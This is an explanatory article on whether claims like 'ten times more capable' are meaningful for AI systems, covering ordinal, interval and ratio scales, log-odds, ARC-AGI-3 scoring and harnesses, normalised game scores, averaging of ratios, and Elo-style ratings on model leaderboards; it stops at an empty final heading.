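# Can one AI system be ten times more capable than another? Logarithmic scales and reference points in AI measurement

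## What "ten times more capable" claims, and which scales allow it

Researchers test what AI systems can do mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, each with a rule for scoring the answers. People use the scores to rank models, concluding for example that OpenAI's language model GPT-5 is more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024. They also draw conclusions about the size of differences, such as that one model is ten times more capable than another or that capability doubles every few months.

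Saying that one system is ten times more capable than another requires more of a measure than saying that it is more capable. It presupposes that capability comes in amounts, that zero on the scale means no capability, and that the ratio between two systems' amounts is the same in every unit. Measurements in minutes and kilograms meet these conditions. Whether a test score, rating or index meets them depends on how its makers obtained the numbers, and plotting those numbers on a logarithmic axis makes no difference. The theory used to distinguish these cases comes largely from psychology, where researchers debated for much of the twentieth century whether they were measuring anything.

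### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether it is possible to measure human sensation. Its 19 members argued at length about a loudness scale that the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens had helped to devise, and they still disagreed when they reported in 1940. Stevens replied in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) that measurement comes in several forms. These forms differ in how far a scale's numbers can change without losing information. A change that loses none is called a permissible transformation.

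| Scale | What the numbers carry | Permissible transformation | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Order only | Any change that preserves the order | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Order and the relative size of differences | x′ = ax + b, with a positive | Degrees Celsius, calendar dates |
| Ratio | Order, differences and ratios | x′ = ax, with a positive | Mass, length, duration |

The Mohs scale of mineral hardness is ordinal, so its numbers show only the order of the minerals. It is based on which minerals scratch which others, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science*. Talc has the value 1 and diamond the value 10, but a mineralogist could change these to 3 and 4,000 without losing any information, as long as the minerals in between stayed in the same order. The scratch test therefore gives no basis for calling diamond ten times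 as hard as talc.

An interval scale has an arbitrary zero and unit, but equal differences on it represent equal differences in the quantity measured. A ratio scale has a true zero, so only the unit is arbitrary, as when lengths are converted from inches to feet. Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, add the absolute scale, such as a count of people in a room, where neither the zero nor the unit can be changed. Narens and Luce (1986) reported that, under certain symmetry conditions, measurement onto the real numbers allows only ratio scales, interval scales and one type between them, which may help explain why the list is short.

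### The test of meaningfulness

Suppes and Zinnes turned the classification into a test. A statement containing measurements is meaningful, in their technical sense, only if no permissible transformation changes whether it is true. A statement that fails the test may sound clear, but its truth depends on how someone chose to assign the numbers.

Take the claim that a day at 20 °C is twice as hot as a day at 10 °C.

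| Scale | Cooler day | Warmer day | Warmer divided by cooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celsius | 10 | 20 | 2.00 |
| Fahrenheit | 50 | 68 | 1.36 |
| Kelvin | 283.15 | 293.15 | 1.035 |
| Rankine | 509.67 | 527.67 | 1.035 |

The claim is true in Celsius and false in Fahrenheit, so it fails as a statement about the temperatures themselves. Ratios of temperatures in kelvins are meaningful because the Kelvin scale starts at absolute zero. The Rankine scale also starts there and differs only in the size of the degree, so the warmer day's temperature is about 3.5% higher on both scales.

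The ratio of two temperature differences, unlike the ratio of two temperatures, is the same in Fahrenheit and Celsius. Suppes and Zinnes give three days with maximum temperatures of 60, 79 and 99 °F. The first rise is 19 degrees and the second is 20, a ratio of 0.95. In Celsius the readings are 15.56, 26.11 and 37.20, and the ratio is again 0.95.

The claim that "capability doubles every few months" needs a ratio scale just as much as "ten times more capable" does, because a doubling time depends on where the scale puts its zero. Suppose a thermometer reads 10, 20 and 40 °C at hourly intervals. The Celsius readings double every hour, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 50, 68 and 104, which rise by a factor of 1.36 in the first hour and 1.53 in the second. Changing only the size of the unit would not affect the doubling time, but Fahrenheit also has a different zero.

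IQ scores do not support ratios, for the same reason that Celsius temperatures do not. Test makers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) at 15 by convention. On this scale, an IQ of 150 looks 50% higher than the average. If they had chosen an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the same person would score 833 and look 67% higher. If they had chosen an average of 0, calculating the ratio would require dividing by zero. Lewis (2026) uses IQ in *General capability*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, to argue that indices of AI capability do not support ratios either.

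IQ differences formally pass the test of meaningfulness, since the step from 100 to 130 is twice the step from 145 to 160 under any such relabelling. But classical IQ tests convert raw scores into ranks and then fit the ranks to a bell curve, so, as Lewis points out, the steps from 85 to 100 and from 130 to 145 are equal only by stipulation. Stevens had classed intelligence scales as ordinal scales meant to approximate interval ones. The test works only after someone has established the scale type, and declaring a scale to be an interval scale does not establish that it is one.

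### What a logarithm adds

The logarithm of a number to base ten is the power of ten that equals it: 2 for 100, 3 for 1,000. Its use in measurement comes from one identity:

log(a) − log(b) = log(a/b)

The difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so equal steps on a logarithmic scale stand for equal multiplications of the underlying quantity.

The decibel is a familiar example of a logarithmic scale. Engineers express a sound's power P in decibels as 10 × log₁₀(P/P₀), where P₀ is a reference power. Each additional 10 decibels multiplies the power by ten. A sound at zero decibels has the reference power, so it isn't silent. Values on a logarithmic scale should be compared by subtracting them, not dividing them. A sound at 60 decibels is 30 decibels above a sound at 30, so it has a thousand times the power, although 60 is twice 30.

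Earthquake magnitudes show why a ratio needs a named quantity. The note *What is a Ratio Scale?* describes an earthquake of magnitude 2 on the Richter scale as ten times more "severe" than one of magnitude 1. Each step in magnitude represents a tenfold increase in the ground motion that a seismograph records, but about a 32-fold increase in the energy released. "Severe" could mean either quantity, or the damage, which follows neither ratio.

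Stevens held that logarithms are properly used only with ratio scales, and the algebra in Suppes and Zinnes helps explain why. Changing the unit of a ratio scale replaces x with kx, and log(kx) is log(x) + log(k). The change therefore shifts the zero of the logarithmic scale but leaves differences between logarithms the same. If the underlying quantity doubles every d months, so that q(t) = q₀ × 2^(t/d), its logarithm to base two is log₂(q₀) + t/d, which is a straight line when plotted against time. A logarithmic axis makes steady multiplication easy to see, but the ratios it displays come from the original scale.

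Without meaningful ratios, a logarithmic axis has nothing to display. If a tester knows only that AI system A is weaker than B and B is weaker than C, the labels 1, 10 and 100 fit that order as well as 1, 2 and 1,000 do. On a logarithmic axis, the first set rises in equal steps, while in the second set the step from B to C is much larger than the step from A to B.

We can convert a difference on an interval scale into a ratio by treating the scale as logarithmic, but the ratio depends on how many points stand for a given factor. When two models score 20 points apart on an index, the stronger one has four times as much of something if every 10 points stand for a doubling, and a hundred times as much if they stand for a factor of ten. Changing the unit so that the index is multiplied by a raises every such ratio r to the power a. We therefore need a fact from outside the index to choose the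 conversion. Some scales come with one. In Elo ratings, which began in chess, a gap in points converts into odds of winning.

### Odds and log-odds

AI measurement often uses odds because they turn a percentage into a number with no upper limit. The odds are the probability of success, p, divided by the probability of failure, or p/(1 − p). A success rate of 50% means odds of 1, and 80% means odds of 4. A success rate of 60% can't be doubled because the result would exceed 100%, but doubling its odds from 1.5 to 3 raises the rate to 75%. Multiplying the odds by ten raises a success rate of 50% to about 91%, and multiplying them by ten again raises it to about 99%.

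The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, usually the natural logarithm. They run from minus infinity to plus infinity and are zero at a 50% success rate. With the natural logarithm, log-odds of 1 correspond to a success rate of about 73%, log-odds of 2 to about 88%, and log-odds of −1 to about 27%.

Odds have no arbitrary zero or unit, so "ten times the odds" passes the test of meaningfulness. But it describes success on a particular set of questions or against a particular opponent, and concluding that a system is "ten times more capable" requires a further argument.

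### From a score to a capability

Lewis breaks that argument into two steps. The first goes from the score to whatever the test measures, and the second from there to the capability people care about. For example, a software benchmark gives the percentage of problems a system solves. That percentage is evidence of some skill at problems of that kind, and people care about the skill as part of being good at software engineering.

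His example is a maths test on which one pupil gets 6 out of 10 and another gets 4. The first is probably better at maths, but it would be absurd to call them 50% better, even though 6 is 50% more than 4. To see where the ratio comes from, suppose that the stronger pupil got right every question that the weaker one did, and that the teacher then changes the mix of questions.

| Version of the test | Stronger pupil | Weaker pupil | Ratio of scores | Ratio of odds |
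|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ten questions | 6/10 | 4/10 | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| Without two questions that both got right | 4/8 | 2/8 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| With ten more easy questions that both get right | 16/20 | 14/20 | 1.14 | 1.71 |
| Without all four questions that both got right | 2/6 | 0/6 | Undefined | Undefined |

The pupils and their order are the same in every row, but the ratio of their scores depends on how many easy questions the teacher included. Converting the scores to odds does not remove this dependence. If we know only that the score rises with ability, a higher score still indicates higher ability, but a score ratio of 1.5 is compatible with any ratio of abilities above 1.

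Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that benchmark results only look like direct measurements, because treating a score as evidence of capability assumes a theory of what capability is. Most AI evaluations implicitly use classical test theory, in which an observed score is a true score plus random error, and the average over all questions is the estimate of the true score. Item response theory, the modern alternative from educational testing, infers an unobserved ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers, and lets questions differ in difficulty and in how sharply they separate strong from weak models. Two models with the same percentage can then receive different ability estimates if they fail on different questions. Jo and Wilson add that both theories treat errors as random, which is a fair approximation for people. AI models also make systematic errors that shift with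 the phrasing of a question or the model's settings, and repeating the test with the same wording does not average these out.

The second step can fail even when the first is sound. A person who runs 100 metres in 20 seconds is about half as fast as a professional sprinter, and Lewis accepts this ratio with few reservations because a stopwatch measures almost exactly what is being compared. Running speed also helps a footballer, but one who runs 10% faster is not 10% better at football. Even the first step is doubtful for ball control, because nobody knows whether equal gains on a skills test are equal gains in control.

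A claim about ratio therefore needs much stronger evidence than a claim about order. "A is probably better than B" requires only that the score tends to rise with what the test measures, and that this in turn tends to rise with the capability. For "A is ten times better than B", Lewis requires the score to have an almost lawlike relation to what the test measures, which must itself be nearly identical to the capability. He borrows a comparison from an earlier post by Lizka Vaintrob, who likened benchmark scores to reflections in a funhouse mirror that stretch some regions of capability and squeeze others by unknown amounts.

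The ratios become large if we measure results instead of skills. Lewis observes that the greatest footballers do not run ten times faster or kick ten times harder than ordinary professionals, yet they win championships and earn money on a very different scale. Small advantages may compound, or nearly all the rewards in a tournament may go to whoever wins, even by a narrow margin. Under either explanation, "ten times the earnings" is a clear claim about earnings, but it leaves open how far apart the players are in ability.

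### What an anchor fixes

Many AI scales depend on an anchor, which is a system, task or population whose value the scale's makers fix so that they can express all other values relative to it. How much of the scale an anchor determines depends on how many choices the scale leaves open.

On a ratio scale, only the unit must be chosen, and one reference point fixes it. When Suppes and Zinnes wrote, a platinum-iridium cylinder near Paris defined the kilogram, and a balance determined the mass of everything else relative to it. On an interval scale, both the zero and the unit must be chosen, and two reference points fix them. The Celsius scale uses the freezing and boiling points of water, set at 0 and 100. The Epoch Capabilities Index, an overall score that the research institute Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks, uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A single population can also fix both,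 as on the IQ scale, where the average person supplies the reference point and the spread among people supplies the unit. For decibels, a reference power fixes the zero, and the formula fixes the unit.

Anchors do not change a scale's type. If a scale assigns 0 to the weakest model on record and 100 to a human expert, a score of 80 still does not mean twice the capability of a score of 40, because 0 marks the weakest model's capability rather than no capability at all. A new anchor value also provides no new information about the model assigned to it. Lewis notes that GPT-5's score on Epoch's index changed from 2.7 to 150 because Epoch had changed how it set the scale.

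On an ordinal scale, fixing the values of the anchors does not determine the value of any other object. Suppes and Zinnes show that values can remain very uncertain even when an observer can also compare the gaps between objects. In their example, a, b and c are in rising order, and the gap from b to c is larger than the gap from a to b. If a is set at 1 and b at 1.5, c can take any value above 2, even a million. With 20 or more objects and a full ordering of the gaps between them, the possible values are more restricted, and they come close to an interval scale if no gap is extremely large or small.

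This might work for AI capability, since people can sometimes rank gaps that they cannot measure. Lewis gives the example of democracy. Iceland is more democratic than the United States, which is more democratic than North Korea, and the second gap is clearly larger. If a panel consistently ranked the gaps between 20 AI models, the result would be close to an interval scale, with no formula needed to link scores to ability, but it would still not support ratios. The panel members would also have to agree, which is doubtful because, according to Lewis, people's intuitions about AI differ much more than their intuitions about hot and cold.

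Choosing good fixed points for a scale takes empirical work. Measurement theorists regard the zero of the Celsius scale as arbitrary in principle, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that choosing fixed points involved complex empirical considerations in practice. A fixed point is useful only if it stays the same when different people reproduce it in different places.

### Is capability a quantity?

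Researchers can use Stevens's scheme to work out what follows from a scale's type. The psychologist Joel Michell complained that his colleagues had gone straight to building instruments without first asking whether their scales measure quantities at all. In *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, Michell (1997) distinguishes the scientific task of testing whether an attribute has the structure of a quantity, which logically comes first, from the instrumental task of building procedures that estimate its amounts.

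The mathematician Otto Hölder published an exact description of this structure in 1901. Michell's version has five conditions. Any two different amounts must differ by a third amount of the same kind. Amounts must add up to the same total in any order and in any grouping. Another amount must lie between any two amounts, and the sequence must have no gaps. Hölder proved that if an attribute satisfies such conditions, any amount a equals r times any other amount b, for some positive real number r. "Ten times" is the case r = 10. On this older definition, measuring means finding the ratio between an amount and a unit of the same attribute.

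That intelligence has such a structure is an empirical hypothesis that may be false. Michell thinks psychologists were able to overlook this because Stevens defined measurement as assigning numerals to things according to rules, which lets anyone with a rule claim to measure. He looked up the definition of measurement in 44 psychology books at a European university library and found that 39 followed Stevens's pattern and none resembled the definition physicists use. He calls measuring without doing the scientific task "at best speculation and, at worst, a pretence at science". Lewis extends this criticism to AI indices that use the same statistical models as psychological tests.

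The main reply comes from the history of the thermometer, which Hasok Chang tells in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). People built thermometers and used them successfully long before anyone had a theory of what a degree was. Liquids do not expand quite evenly, so a mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer that agree at two fixed points give different readings elsewhere, and at first nobody could say which was right. Investigators alternately improved the instruments and the theory until both were sound. If they had waited for proof that temperature was a quantity, they would have lacked the data needed to prove it. The philosopher Mariam Thalos defends the related view that certifying a quantity through measurement is in an important sense prior to theorising about it, though not necessarily earlier in time.

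Michell can accept much of this. He grants that the evidence for treating temperature and density as quantities is entirely indirect, since nobody can lay two temperatures end to end like rods. He asks for a test of the hypothesis that an attribute is a quantity, and an indirect test would do. The thermometer shows that useful instruments can come before that test.

On ratios, however, the history of temperature supports him. A thermometer-maker with two fixed points and a column of mercury could measure differences in temperature, assuming that mercury expands evenly, but could not say that one body was twice as hot as another. Thermodynamics later supplied a true zero and a physical meaning for such ratios. The ratio of two absolute temperatures equals the ratio of the heat an ideal engine takes in at the higher temperature to the heat it gives off at the lower.

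Lewis thinks that AI research could proceed the same way, with the advantage that AI models are in some ways easier to study than people. They do not tire, and experimenters can reset them or disable parts of them at will. But he also thinks that AI research starts from a worse position than thermometry did, because mercury and alcohol thermometers disagreed by small amounts, whereas measures of AI progress trace curves of quite different shapes. Researchers also have very few reference points like the freezing point of water to calibrate these measures against.

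## Percentage scores and scores divided by a human or machine baseline

Most benchmarks report a percentage, and when early models score close to zero, later models can score many times higher. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games that the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation released as a benchmark in March 2026. The April revision of the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the best language model at release, with a score of 0.50%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in September, under the conditions the foundation uses to compare models from different companies. Astra's score is 125 times as high, but whether Astra is 125 times better at such games depends on how ARC Prize computes the score.

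### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a game

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and gets no instructions. It has to find out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to get there, over several levels of rising difficulty. ARC Prize counts the actions a model needs to finish each level and compares them with the number that people needed when they first met the game. The paper defines the score for a level as

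S = min(1, h/a)²

where a is the model's number of actions and h is the human baseline. A level that the model does not finish scores zero. The score for a game is a weighted average in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on, and the total is the plain average over all games. Only moves in the game count as actions. As *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, a model can reason for as long as it likes between moves without losing credit.

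The square in this formula affects every ratio between scores.

| Actions needed, relative to the human baseline | Score without the square | Score with the square | Score with a cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Twice as many | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Five times as many | 20% | 4% | 0.8% |
| Ten times as many | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |

A model that needs twice as many actions as a human is five times as efficient as one that needs ten times as many. Its score is 5 times as high if the score equals efficiency, 25 times as high if efficiency is squared, and 125 times as high if it is cubed. ARC Prize squared efficiency because it considered half credit too generous for a model that needs twice as many actions as a person. Squaring is a reasonable way to separate strong players from mediocre ones, but the designers chose the exponent, and the ratios between scores depend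 on it.

To save money, ARC Prize also stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. A model that would have finished the level in ten times the human number therefore scores zero on it, and the lowest score above zero for a single level is about 4%.

### What the factor of 125 depends on

ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 unpublished games, so a total of 0.50% equals little more than a quarter of one game. If a game has five levels, as in the paper's formula, the first level carries one fifteenth of the weight. A model that matched the human baseline on the first level of four games and solved nothing else would score 0.48%. With one more such level it would score 0.61%, and Astra's lead over it would shrink from a factor of 129 to 103. A model that finished the first level of all 55 games but took 3.65 times as many actions as the human would also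 score 0.50%.

The human baseline matters as much as the exponent. ARC Prize first used the second-best human player on each level as the baseline. In the March version of the paper, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37%, and Opus 4.6 had 0.25%. In April the foundation switched to the median player among those who finished the level, because a single lucky run could otherwise set the standard. It also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that a player could make up for one poor level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* calls the resulting increase in scores, half a percentage point, marginal. That increase would be marginal for a model at 60%, but it is larger than the best model's entire score in March. Because the formula squares the efficiency, raising the baseline by 41% doubles every score below the maximum. The new rule probably explains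 much of Opus 4.6's rise from 0.25% to 0.50%, which also moved it ahead of Gemini.

Even with the scores fixed, there are several ways to form a ratio.

| Change in score | Ratio of the scores | Ratio of the missing credit | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50% to 62.7% | 125 | 2.7 | 335 |
| 62.7% to 99.9% | 1.6 | 373 | 594 |

The third column divides the credit missed in the earlier score by the credit missed in the later one, and the fourth treats each score as if it were a probability of success. By the first ratio, nearly all the progress is in the first step, but by the other two, the second step is larger. Both scores in the second step belong to GPT-6 Astra, so that step does not show progress between models.

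### One model, two harnesses

Astra reached 99.9% with a different harness, the program that shows the game to a model, passes its moves back, and determines how much of its earlier work the model keeps. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company and carries forward notes that the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses the model developer's own memory features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense long histories.

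With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with no extra reasoning effort. With the Standard harness, it scored 62.7% at maximum effort and 17.5% at low effort, a difference of a factor of 3.6. In July, OpenAI found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and described it in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The paper itself reports the extreme case. On one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one built by researchers at Duke University, while on another game it scored 0.0% both ways.

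Many people nevertheless compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored on the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's launch coverage did so. That comparison gives a ratio of about 13, while the like-for-like ratio is 8. The comparison with March is not perfectly like for like either, because ARC Prize had meanwhile reworded its standard prompt to explicitly invite models to carry information forward, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*.

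Later models have scored at or near the top of the scale. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported in November that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% in the same month. That table does not name the harness, but it lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, so its recent figures probably belong with the Provider Adapter results.

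### Floor, ceiling and the mix of items

Percentage scores can be used to say that one system solved twice as many items as another, but not that it is twice as capable, as the two pupils' maths test showed. The two ends of the scale and the choice of items distort the comparison of capability.

At the floor of a benchmark, every item is too hard, so weak and very weak models get the same score. xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 0.00% on ARC-AGI-3 at release. Any model that scored above zero is infinitely better than Grok by the ratio of their scores, although Grok presumably had some ability to play games.

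At the ceiling, all the items are too easy, and no future model can score more than 200 times as high as Opus 4.6's 0.50%, however good it is. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra already used on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. Without a cap, the squared formula would give a model 400% on a level it finished in half the human's actions and 1,600% on one it finished in a quarter. With the cap, both get 115%. In a forum post, momom2 objects that the cap rules out measuring superhuman play and makes the score close to a yes-or-no test. ARC Prize introduced it so that a single level could not swamp the average for a game if a model found a trick that finished a 20-action level in two actions. It has since published Astra's action counts separately, and these still show differences that the cap removes from the score.

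Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, two models from July 2026, show how far a ratio can depend on where the items lie.

| Benchmark | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 | Opus 5 divided by GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 97.5% | 97.5% | 1.00 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 90.4% | 92.5% | 0.98 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 30.16% | 7.78% | 3.88 |

The same organisation designed all three benchmarks to test reasoning on unfamiliar puzzles. Both models score near the maximum on the first. On the third, GPT-5.6 scores near zero, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* could accurately report that Opus 5 had scored nearly four times the previous record. The same article describes Witness, Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of puzzle games. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, a statistical tie with two other models, and improved far less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, than it had on ARC-AGI-3.

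A benchmark's designer decides how many questions to include at each level of difficulty. If all 1,000 questions are about equally difficult, the benchmark separates models of nearly equal ability very well but gives all other models 0% or 100%. Spreading the questions across difficulty levels covers a wider range of ability, but leaves fewer questions and more noise at each level. Both designs are sensible, but the same improvement in a model produces a sudden jump in score on the first and a gradual rise on the second.

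A difference between percentage scores can be hard to interpret. FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI maintains, originally had 300 problems in its three lower tiers, so a rise of 20 percentage points meant 60 more problems solved. The model might have become better at mathematics in general, or it might have learned one technique that all 60 problems needed. The percentage would be the same, and only the problems themselves would show which had happened. A score of 50% also does not mean that mathematics is half automated.

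The mix of problems can even determine which model scores higher. Suppose one model solves 40% of the easier problems and 20% of the hardest, while another solves 60% and 5%. On a test with 100 problems of each kind, the first solves 60 and the second 65. If the designer adds another 100 of the hardest problems, the first solves 80 and the second 70. A percentage therefore reliably ranks models by capability only when roughly the same problems are hard for all of them.

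### Dividing by a reference machine or a human

ARC Prize's comparison with a human player is an example of an older practice of dividing results by a reference, which computer engineers have used since the 1980s to compare the speed of machines. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), an industry consortium, times a machine on a set of programs. For each program, it divides a fixed reference machine's time by the tested machine's time. The reference for SPEC's first set of programs, in 1989, was the VAX-11/780, a 1970s minicomputer. A result of 20 on one program means that the tested machine ran it 20 times as fast as the VAX. Running time has a true zero, so the VAX only sets the unit of the scale.

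Game scores are harder to divide, since their zero is often arbitrary. In 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind trained a program, DQN, to play 49 games for the Atari 2600 console. They expressed its results with two reference points, a player that pressed buttons at random and a professional human games tester:

normalised score = 100% × (program − random) / (human − random)

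In Pong, a player's score is its own points minus the opponent's. The random player averaged −20.7, the human 9.3 and DQN 18.9. DQN's raw score was about twice the human's, but its normalised score was 132%, because it scored 39.6 points above random and the human scored 30.0 above. Neither ratio measures how much more skilled DQN was, since the formula sets a zero and a unit for points but doesn't establish how points relate to skill. In Breakout, where a good player can keep collecting points for a long time, DQN's normalised score was 1,327%. In Montezuma's Revenge, which requires long sequences of correct moves before any reward, it was 0%.

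A score divided by a human baseline also depends on which people set the baseline. ARC Prize describes its games as 100% solvable by people, and it required at least two people to have finished each game. But on the 25 public games, people finished only 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. The baseline for each level is the median among those who completed it, so a score of 100% represents a typical successful player rather than a typical player.

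### Averaging ratios

SPEC, DeepMind and ARC Prize all had to combine many ratios into one number, and the result depended on how they averaged them. Philip Fleming and John Wallace explained this problem in their 1986 paper *How Not to Lie with Statistics*. It can arise with only two machines, A and B, and two tasks.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
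| A's time | 1 s | 100 s | 50.5 s | 10 s |
| B's time | 10 s | 10 s | 10 s | 10 s |
| B's time divided by A's | 10 | 0.1 | 5.05 | 1 |
| A's time divided by B's | 0.1 | 10 | 5.05 | 1 |

The average results contradict each other, because machine B looks about five times slower when A is the reference, and A looks about five times slower when B is the reference. With the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n numbers, the machines come out equal whichever one is the reference.

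The ratio between two machines' scores does not depend on the reference machine. If the reference takes time r on a task and machines A and B take times a and b, their scores are r/a and r/b, and the ratio of A's score to B's is b/a. The geometric mean of scores on several tasks keeps this property, because the geometric mean of quotients equals the quotient of the geometric means. Changing the reference therefore multiplies every machine's overall score by the same factor and leaves the ratios between machines unchanged. SPEC uses the geometric mean for this reason. Taking the geometric mean is equivalent to averaging the logarithms of the scores and converting back, so being ten times faster than the reference on one task exactly offsets being ten times slower on another.

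The geometric mean is consistent, but it doesn't measure the time anyone spends. A user who runs each task once waits 101 seconds with machine A and 20 seconds with machine B, so B is about five times faster for that user. Someone who runs task 1 a hundred times for every run of task 2 waits 200 seconds with A and 1,010 with B, so A is about five times faster. The machines have the same geometric mean even though their speeds differ greatly for both users. Total time is a better comparison for users who know which tasks they will run and how often.

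ARC-AGI-3 averages its squared ratios arithmetically, so changing the human baseline can change the ratio between two models' scores. Suppose the baseline is 10 actions on each of two equally weighted levels. One model needs 20 actions on the first level and 50 on the second, the other needs 50 and 20, and both score 14.5%. If new human data raise the baseline on the first level to 14, the first model scores 26.5% and the second 16.4%, so the first model's score is now 1.6 times the second's. A geometric mean would have kept the scores equal, but it would also give zero to any model that failed a single level, which makes it useless for a test on which most models fail most levels.

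### New versions of a composite index

An index that averages several benchmarks has the same problems, and its scores are also hard to compare across versions because its makers replace tests that have become too easy for models. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, publishes one such index, the Intelligence Index. GPT-6 Astra reportedly scored 61 on one version and 53 on a later one, which does not mean that the model got worse.

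Changing the tests in an index changes the ratios between models' scores as well as the scores themselves. Suppose an index is the plain average of three tests, on which model X scores 95, 80 and 35 and model Y scores 95, 60 and 15. X's index value is 70 and Y's is 57, a ratio of 1.24. The makers then replace the first test, on which both models are near the ceiling, with a harder one on which X scores 20 and Y scores 5. The index values become 45 and 27, a ratio of 1.69. No single factor converts old index values to new ones, because X keeps 64% of its old value and Y only 47%.

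## Elo ratings: a tenfold ratio of winning odds

A rating system for contests needs only a record of who beat whom, unlike a composite index. Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess player, devised the best-known one for the United States Chess Federation around 1960. Websites that ask people to choose between two language models' answers now use a closely related system.

### From ratings to odds

If player A has the rating S_A and player B has S_B, Elo's formula is

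P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((S_B − S_A)/400))

Dividing this probability by the probability that A loses gives the odds:

P / (1 − P) = 10^((S_A − S_B)/400)

Every 400 points of lead therefore multiply the odds of winning by ten.

| A's lead in points | Odds that A wins | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 120 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
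| 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry had published an equivalent formula in 1952. To get from Elo's version to theirs, define a player's strength as π = 10^(S/400) and multiply the top and bottom of Elo's fraction by π_A. The result is

P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

and the odds are simply π_A/π_B. A player with twice the strength of another has twice the odds of winning against any given opponent.

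A player rated 2000 has strength 10^5 and a player rated 1000 has strength 10^2.5, so the odds are 316 to 1, even though one rating is only twice the other. If the chess federation added 1000 points to everyone's rating, the two players would have 3000 and 2000, a ratio of 1.5 instead of 2. The gap between them would stay the same, and so would the odds, because every strength would be multiplied by 316. Ratings therefore have an arbitrary zero, and only differences between them are meaningful. Strengths form a ratio scale, on which zero means losing every game against everyone.

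### How a leaderboard turns votes into ratings

The research group LMSYS opened the website Chatbot Arena in 2023. The site later became a company, LMArena, now called Arena. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes that one is better, that they tie, or that both are bad. The site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the reveal affect the ranking.

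LMSYS at first updated the ratings after every vote, as chess federations do after games. The winner gains, and the loser loses, a constant K times the difference between the actual and expected result. As LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains, a large K gives more weight to recent games, which makes sense for a new player who is improving quickly. With language models, this method made the ratings fluctuate considerably. LMSYS tried shuffling the votes into 1,000 orders. The leaderboard now uses a Bradley–Terry fit, which finds the strengths that make the whole record of votes most probable, whatever their order.

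The votes determine only ratios between strengths, so someone has to choose the zero of the ratings, for example by fixing one model's rating or the average of all models. Suppose three models have ratings of 900, 1000 and 1100, with the average set at 1000. If a new model enters 300 points above the best of them, the average rises to 1100, and every rating must drop by 100 points to bring it back to 1000. The three old models now have ratings of 800, 900 and 1000, although voters' opinions of them have not changed.

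Arena multiplies the fitted coefficients by 400 and adds 1000 to put them in the range of chess ratings. It calls this rescaling "a purely cosmetic transformation". If the fit centres the coefficients on zero, an average model has a rating of 1000.

A rating means little by itself. The example in LMArena's published code, *Arena-Rank*, gives Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 1124 points, while LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* gave it 1451 in October 2025. A different zero point could explain the whole 327-point difference, but not the change in Gemini's lead over OpenAI's o3, which is 45 points (odds of 1.29 to 1) in the example and 12 points (1.07 to 1) on the leaderboard. The leads differ because the two sets of ratings are calculated from different votes, and perhaps because they treat writing style differently.

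### What changes when the pool or the voters change

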